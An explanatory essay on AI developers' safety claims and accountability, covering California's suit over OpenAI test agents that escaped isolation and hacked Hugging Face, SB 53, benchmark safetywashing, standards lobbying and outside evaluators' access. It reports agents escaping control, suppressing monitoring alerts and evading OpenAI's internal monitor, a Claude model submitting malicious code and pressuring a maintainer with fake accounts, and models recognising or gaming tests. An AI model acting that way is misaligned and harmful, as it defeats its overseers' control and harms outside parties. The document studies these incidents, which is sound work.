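In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the state had joined a coalition of 15 states demanding an explanation.

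California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public". According to the introduction's summary, OpenAI told the public that it ran its tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", with "robust monitoring" and secure research environments. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted to it that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

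An escape shows that the controls failed, but not that OpenAI knew they were weak when it praised them. California alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had got out. If staff missed the signs, OpenAI was careless, but its assurances may have been sincere. The charge of deliberate deception becomes much stronger if staff saw the signs and the company kept reassuring the public. California can win without proving which happened, because its Unfair Competition Law does not require intent.

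OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has some grounds for saying so, since Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its own models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. But a rival's similar accident has no bearing on whether OpenAI described its own controls truthfully.

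In a fuller statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI also stressed its openness since the incident, citing a detailed technical report, a separate independent report that it had commissioned, and notices to the affected organisations. California alleges that the company was much less open with investigators, answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Both accounts could be true, since a firm may publish a good deal about an accident and still resist handing over documents that lawyers could use against it.

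The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it operates, give up profits from the alleged practices, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. One difficulty will be showing that the assurances mattered to customers. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals probably never thought about how OpenAI isolates its experiments, but a bank that gives OpenAI's agents access to its systems might well have chosen another supplier without those assurances.

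### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how the developers manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and tell the truth about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general enforces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only against these larger developers.

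The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks or a model escaping control. A false claim about ordinary hallucinations falls outside this definition. The law also exempts statements that a firm made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An analysis by the California Assembly lists this exemption among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. Developers can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

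The first known attempt to use the law came within weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office has announced no penalty under the law since.

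The law separately requires firms to report accidents, and the Hugging Face incident then showed a limit of that duty. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's view that the break-in did not meet the threshold for reporting. Legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The narrower reporting duty does not exempt false statements about the incident, because a firm can misdescribe its control of a catastrophic risk even if no catastrophe follows.

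The title page of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, not SB 53. The state may rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it sue over breaches of other statutes. The older law also has practical advantages for the state. It lacks SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and 400 violations at $2,500 each would cost as much as one maximum penalty under SB 53.

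Enforcement of SB 53 depends on someone noticing a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and an attorney general who suspects a violation. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) presents the law more favourably, as a way to collect evidence for later policy, but also wants California to improve its ability to assess developers' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so the same weakness could spread.

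### Candour or silence

Grossman's apple seller disclosed everything partly because he could not lie. Laws against deception bring real markets closer to that condition. If buyers can trust published figures, a vendor with a good result gains more by publishing it, and a vendor that publishes nothing looks worse.

Liability can also discourage true statements. Suppose publishing an accurate error rate would bring a vendor $2 million in sales, with a 5% chance of a $10 million lawsuit from customers who misread it. The expected cost is $500,000, so the vendor publishes. If injured customers could also use the figure to prove that the vendor knew about the fault, at an expected cost of another $2 million, the total would rise to $2.5 million and the vendor would be better off not publishing.

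The suits against OpenAI show that developers have reason to fear their safety disclosures will be used against them. Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give "advice on committing crimes", as proof that the company knew of the danger. California's attorney general similarly cites OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer who read both complaints might well advise other developers to publish less.

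Saying nothing also carries legal risk. Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to warn, and the law on deception covers omissions. The safest course is often a broad warning, which helped OpenAI in the Walters case and discloses nothing specific. The rule on evidence also encourages vagueness. A claim of "98 percent" accuracy is easier to disprove in court than one of "high accuracy", so a cautious vendor has a reason to replace its numbers with adjectives, as many had already done in their FactSheets.

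There is little sign so far that SB 53 has discouraged the largest developers from disclosing risks. Eight months after it took effect, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level of cybersecurity ability. This is weak evidence about the effect of liability for false statements, because the law also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A rule that only punished false statements might have had a different effect. Developers also send the state risk assessments for models they use internally, but legislators chose to keep those confidential.

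The good-faith exception seems a sensible compromise, since it protects a developer that makes a careful estimate that turns out to be wrong. Legislators could go further and stop plaintiffs from using a firm's published admissions against it. That would encourage candour, but it would also help a firm that described a danger accurately and then did nothing about it.

### Why the filed cases are a poor sample

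Regulators choose cases they can win and the public will care about. A precise figure makes a case easier to win because it can be tested. Suppose 200 vendors exaggerate, 20 with precise figures and 180 with vague claims. If regulators catch 10% of the first group and 1% of the second, they will bring about two cases against each group. Someone who read only the case files would think that half of all exaggerations involve precise figures, when the true share is one in ten.

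Many false claims also never come to a regulator's attention. Customers often don't notice a false answer, and a business customer that does may negotiate a refund in private or go to arbitration, where documents stay confidential. Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations, and the tools then did badly in an independent test, yet no regulator is known to have brought a case against the vendors. Their customers were lawyers, whom an attorney general may feel less need to protect than children or hospital patients.

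The number of suits against OpenAI doesn't show that it is less honest than its rivals. ChatGPT has so many users that even a low rate of harm would mean many injured people and a lot of publicity. Politics may also influence who sues. Seven of the eight states that filed in October have Republican attorneys general, as does Florida, while California's is a Democrat. Interest from both parties makes it less likely that the accusations are merely partisan, but elected officials in either party gain from confronting a famous company.

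A small company's settlement is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a firm the size of Workado can seldom afford years of litigation and may accept an order even if it has a good defence. OpenAI can afford to fight, so its cases are more likely to produce internal emails and test results that would show what it knew when it made its claims.

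## Research agendas and technical standards

Firms influence which faults researchers study and which tests count as proof of quality. If nobody has studied a fault or agreed on how to measure it, a vendor can leave it out of its documentation without hiding any measurements.

### What company researchers publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, comparing five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six US universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories, including alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends), testing, and ethics and bias. They also searched titles and abstracts for keywords on high-risk uses and harms, such as "clinician" and "hallucinations".

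Each paper was divided among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the universities published 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. But the company papers averaged 78 citations, against 22 for the university papers, so the subjects that companies choose have a large influence on the field.

Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of company papers covered the high-risk subjects, compared with 6% of university papers. They argue that companies have economic reasons not to study or publicise problems that could hurt sales or attract regulation. Their counts by subject are more favourable to the companies on some faults than that summary suggests. The percentages below are calculated from those counts as shares of all the papers each group published.

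| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |

Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their publications to accuracy as universities did. This makes commercial sense, because customers will pay for a model that makes up less. Companies published relatively little on medicine and misinformation, where an unfavorable finding might help someone sue. But universities have medical schools and teaching hospitals, which could explain much of the gap in medicine without any commercial motive.

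The counts have several weaknesses. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where companies publish many of their results on hallucination. They also did not collect papers from Meta's website, and their data omitted an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. They report a total of 9,439 papers, but their table lists only 8,261. The difference of 1,178 equals the number of safety papers, so they may have counted those papers twice. None of this changes the table above much, but its numbers are small enough that a few misclassified papers would matter.

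A count of publications also cannot show what companies study in private. A company that researched addiction thoroughly but published nothing would have the same count as one that never studied it. Universities, which have no product to protect, also published little on the high-risk subjects. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to outside researchers not having records of how people use the products. The companies have these records but could face lawsuits if they published what the records contain. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose giving approved outsiders access to the records, with legal protection for companies that share them.

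They also blame an intellectual tradition that focuses on catastrophic risks from the model itself. This is an alternative to the commercial explanation, since someone who sincerely expects AI to threaten humanity would also spend little time on misleading financial advice.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Even when companies publish safety research, the results may reflect general ability rather than safety. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues that shares its title with the earlier online essay, examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability.

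Ren and colleagues collected the scores of dozens of chat models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, using a statistical method that finds the single scale on which the models differ most. Then they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. With n models, and a difference d between each model's two ranks, the usual formula is

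correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

If five models have the same order on both tests except that the top two swap places, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. One was TruthfulQA, which tests models on common misconceptions and which developers had used as evidence of truthfulness. Suppose that models as capable as a developer's old model usually score 60 on such a test, and models as capable as its new one usually score 74. If the developer's own models score 60 and 75, it can truthfully announce a 15-point gain in safety, although 14 of those points would be expected from the increase in capability and would probably have come without a safety team.

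The choice of formula can be enough to create this problem. The Brier score, for example, tests whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), squares it and averages the results, so lower is better. A model that is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time has a Brier score of

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

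A model that is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time has a Brier score of 0.09. A model that knows less would get a higher, worse score, even if its confidence matched its accuracy just as well. A measure that only compares confidence with accuracy would give both models an error of zero. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score closely followed capability, while a measure of this second kind did not.

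Safety tests that correlate with capability can still be useful to customers, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer whatever the cause. The correlation matters more for research funding and a firm's reputation, because capability would have improved anyway and the firm should not get extra credit for it as safety work. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove a test is good either. A test that produced random numbers would have no correlation with capability.

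Hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis provide a rough later check. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate but hallucinated at different rates, and Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Gemini 4 Carbon but had a far higher hallucination rate. The measure seems to separate caution from knowledge.

Training can also raise a safety score without making the model safer. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether developers have simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks they report. Checking whether the score correlates with capability would not reveal this, because the score could rise while capability stayed the same.

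### Research that firms hold back, and research they publish

In April 2025, Heikkilä and Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff said that generative AI papers the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before releasing a study. One researcher said the company would not want to publish a paper that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models.

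Google DeepMind continued to publish many papers, and someone close to the company told the newspaper that it did not block work on security flaws. Strauss and colleagues' data fit the report but do not confirm it. They show an especially steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, but the company was also changing from a research laboratory into a product developer, and product work leaves less time for papers. A six-month delay is good evidence that Google wanted to keep useful methods from competitors. Only the remark about unflattering comparisons suggests that it also wanted to hide faults, though its own researchers had published the disappointing results on sparse autoencoders in March 2025.

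The evidence about OpenAI is more disputed. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three deny this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

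An outsider can't settle this without knowing what information the researchers shared and what their agreement with METR allowed. OpenAI punished them for candour if they gave METR facts it needed to do its work, but most companies would have reacted the same way if they passed on unrelated secrets. Either way, colleagues may have become more careful about what they tell outsiders, as the three said they feared.

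Thirteen days later, METR published unflattering findings about OpenAI in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). Two researchers, one from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI had given them the access they needed to find this out, and has since extended its monitoring.

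Anthropic publicly criticised its own model the same month. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls this "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute says the incident did no harm.

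This fault also implies capability, since deceiving a software maintainer takes skill, but few customers would want an assistant that behaves this way. The publication is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because the institute also reported on the incident and Anthropic probably could not have kept it quiet. Anthropic had more choice over its wording, and it used a harsh phrase when it could have written "unexpected behaviour".

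The institute also replayed the scenario with newer Claude models. These attacked less often, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could therefore mean that the newer models are better behaved or that they recognise a test. A launch announcement that gave only the attack rate would lead readers to assume better behaviour.

### Who writes the European rules

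Companies also help decide which tests the law will recognise. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to state it in the instructions. The Act does not set a minimum figure or a method for measuring it. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the technical details. Once the EU has formally adopted the resulting standards, developers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law.

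In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, identified 143 members of the committee. About 55% worked for companies or consultancies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google, and 9% came from civil society. The group is not neutral, but others can check where the members worked.

Joining a standards committee doesn't give a company control of it, because national standards bodies appoint the delegates and cast the formal votes. Company engineers also know things about testing that few others do. But standards work takes years and is usually unpaid. A large company can assign an employee to it for months, while a small charity has to give up other work to attend a meeting on test methods. Companies could therefore dominate the drafting without planning to weaken the standard. To show that they had weakened it, a critic would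 need to compare drafts and find out who asked for each change, but CEN and CENELEC do not routinely publish their committee papers.

The drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models are public, so outsiders can follow how its provisions changed. Developers can use the voluntary code, which the European Commission received in July 2025, to meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. In *Coded for privileged access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that model developers got separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had much less opportunity to speak.

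One important provision of the code concerns outside testing of the models that pose the greatest risks. The first draft, in November 2024, committed developers to enable independent expert assessment where appropriate. Google then publicly criticised the proposals on third-party testing. The third draft, in March 2025, made outside assessment before release a firm commitment, with exceptions. The final code keeps the requirement but asks for outside evaluations of the model rather than an outside assessment of risk more generally.

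The final code also exempts a developer from bringing in outside evaluators if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

Lobbying could explain the exceptions, but so could a shortage of evaluators, since few organisations can test whether a leading model would help someone develop biological weapons. The provision also became stricter between the first and last drafts, which is hard to reconcile with companies simply getting what they wanted. The publication rule is less strict. Developers must publish summaries of their risk reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office gets the fuller report, so it may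 learn about a bad test result that customers never see.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Readers can infer little about a company's faults from its refusal to sign, because developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show the AI Office in another way that they do.

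### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Customers who have no time to read 300 pages of standards may look for a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification to the standard, and several large cloud providers are also certified.

The organisation first decides which of its activities the certificate will cover. It must then adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, decide what to do about them, and check that its procedures work. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and information for users, and the organisation explains in a "statement of applicability" which it uses and why it leaves out the rest. A private certification company, which the organisation pays, audits all this. It normally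 returns for a smaller audit every year and a full one every three years.

None of these steps sets a maximum hallucination rate. Suppose two vendors sell chatbots to hospitals, one with a measured rate of 2% and the other 20%. Both could get the certificate by writing down the risk, naming someone to manage it, telling customers to check the output and scheduling a review, while a third vendor with a rate of 1% and no written procedures could not.

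The certificate still has some value, because a vendor that has to record its risks is less likely to overlook one, and its records may help a customer who asks the right questions. But a hospital manager who reads "certified for responsible AI" could easily think an independent body has tested the chatbot. The vague wording on a sales page does nothing to prevent this mistake, though there is little direct evidence of how buyers interpret these certificates.

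A buyer can check what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers by asking for its scope and the statement of applicability. The scope may include the vendor's cloud service but not the new product it is selling. The European standards committee is writing a separate quality management standard for the AI Act, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set many of its own objectives, while the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights.

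### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In autumn 2026 the leading firms began to disagree openly about a measure that might one day limit their products. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on November 30 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of agreed limits on AI's abilities. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI had published perplexity figures for its own models earlier that month.

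To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text word by word and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. For N words with probabilities p₁ to pN,

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pN)^(1/N)

If the model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be set as a minimum perplexity.

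The measure has advantages. It costs little to run, it doesn't depend on how generously someone marks an essay, and a tester can use text written after the model's training ended. A developer also cannot pick the eight tests out of 40 on which its model looks best or, in this case, worst.

On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

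A developer could game a perplexity test by halving the probability of every real word and assigning the freed probability to nonsense words that its product is set never to use. The measured perplexity would double, from 4 to 8, and the model would appear much weaker. But the real words would keep their relative probabilities, so customers would get the same answers.

Both firms have a commercial interest in this argument. A limit does the most harm to the lab whose model reaches it first, and a lab that relies more on reinforcement learning would have more room under a limit on perplexity. Anthropic might dislike the proposal because it would lose from it, and OpenAI might like it because it would gain. The firms' statements do not establish either motive. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, which a firm that only wanted to block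 the proposal did not need to do.

Researchers can also check Kaplan's technical objections without knowing anyone's motive. They could train several models to the same perplexity, give them different amounts of reinforcement learning, and compare their performance on practical tasks. If the differences are large, perplexity alone is a poor limit, however much Anthropic gains from saying so. An inspector would also find the trick with nonsense words quickly, but only if given access to the code.

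### What outside evaluators may publish

Developers set the terms on which outsiders see their unreleased models and internal records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that access usually depends on private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from its call for more, but OpenAI's contracts support the observation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces clauses that required assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing and treated results from unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information.

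Anthropic had similar power until recently. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers report that they made only minor changes after its comments. An evaluator who expects a veto may still write more cautiously, but readers cannot tell from the published text whether that happened.

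In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders much deeper access. On October 15 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-member METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions. On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms differ between organisations.

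| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, "employee-like" | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests |
| What the firm can remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
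| Other limits on publishing | None reported | Staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything important | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

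Altman had also promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

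Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different pledge, made with other companies at the White House. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. Goodfire will examine the models' internal workings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. This may well make the models safer, but customers will learn less from it than they would from an independent report.

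Transluce is barred from publishing results about internal models, which is a serious gap because the Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models. Transluce's complete findings will still go to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, whose members can act on them.

Anthropic gives METR deeper access but can redact "certain sensitive findings", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its first large assessment under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other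 AI developers".

This reason is commercial and may also be about safety. Anthropic would lose customers to a faster competitor, and it believes that a faster race is dangerous. Its redactions would look the same whether one or both of these concerns motivated them.

METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence was missing, which is better than silence. In Dye's model of disclosure, a firm can hide bad news because outsiders don't know whether it has any news, whereas METR's readers know that the evidence exists and that an independent group has seen it. They cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from it, and METR admits that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

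The private access also revealed a difference in wording between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

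The public sentence was not false, because it agreed with Anthropic's best estimate. But a reader could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3, and would not have learned that Anthropic was unsure whether the factor was above or below two. The difference matters for Anthropic's safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

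Anthropic's wording is hard to explain as a message to investors, who would probably have been more impressed by a factor of two. It makes more sense if the firm wanted to reassure regulators, or if cautious staff did not want to claim they had crossed a threshold without being sure. Readers can question the wording only because Anthropic let METR see both versions and publish the comparison.

Evaluators have interests of their own. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work, and Transluce takes none for its pilot. Both still depend on developers for access, and a developer may not invite back a group that embarrasses it. The right to publish the terms gives some protection, because a refusal would then be public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it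 as an essential part of the agreement.

Cotra's more basic objection is that the field cannot develop safety standards if it must rely on judgements whose evidence is secret. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but the methods for measuring whether people might lose control of an AI are still new. Other researchers can improve them only if they see how the evaluators reached their conclusions. Some of the secrecy could be temporary. A training method that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, so a developer could agree in advance to release the redacted evidence after a fixed delay, unless it would also help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system.
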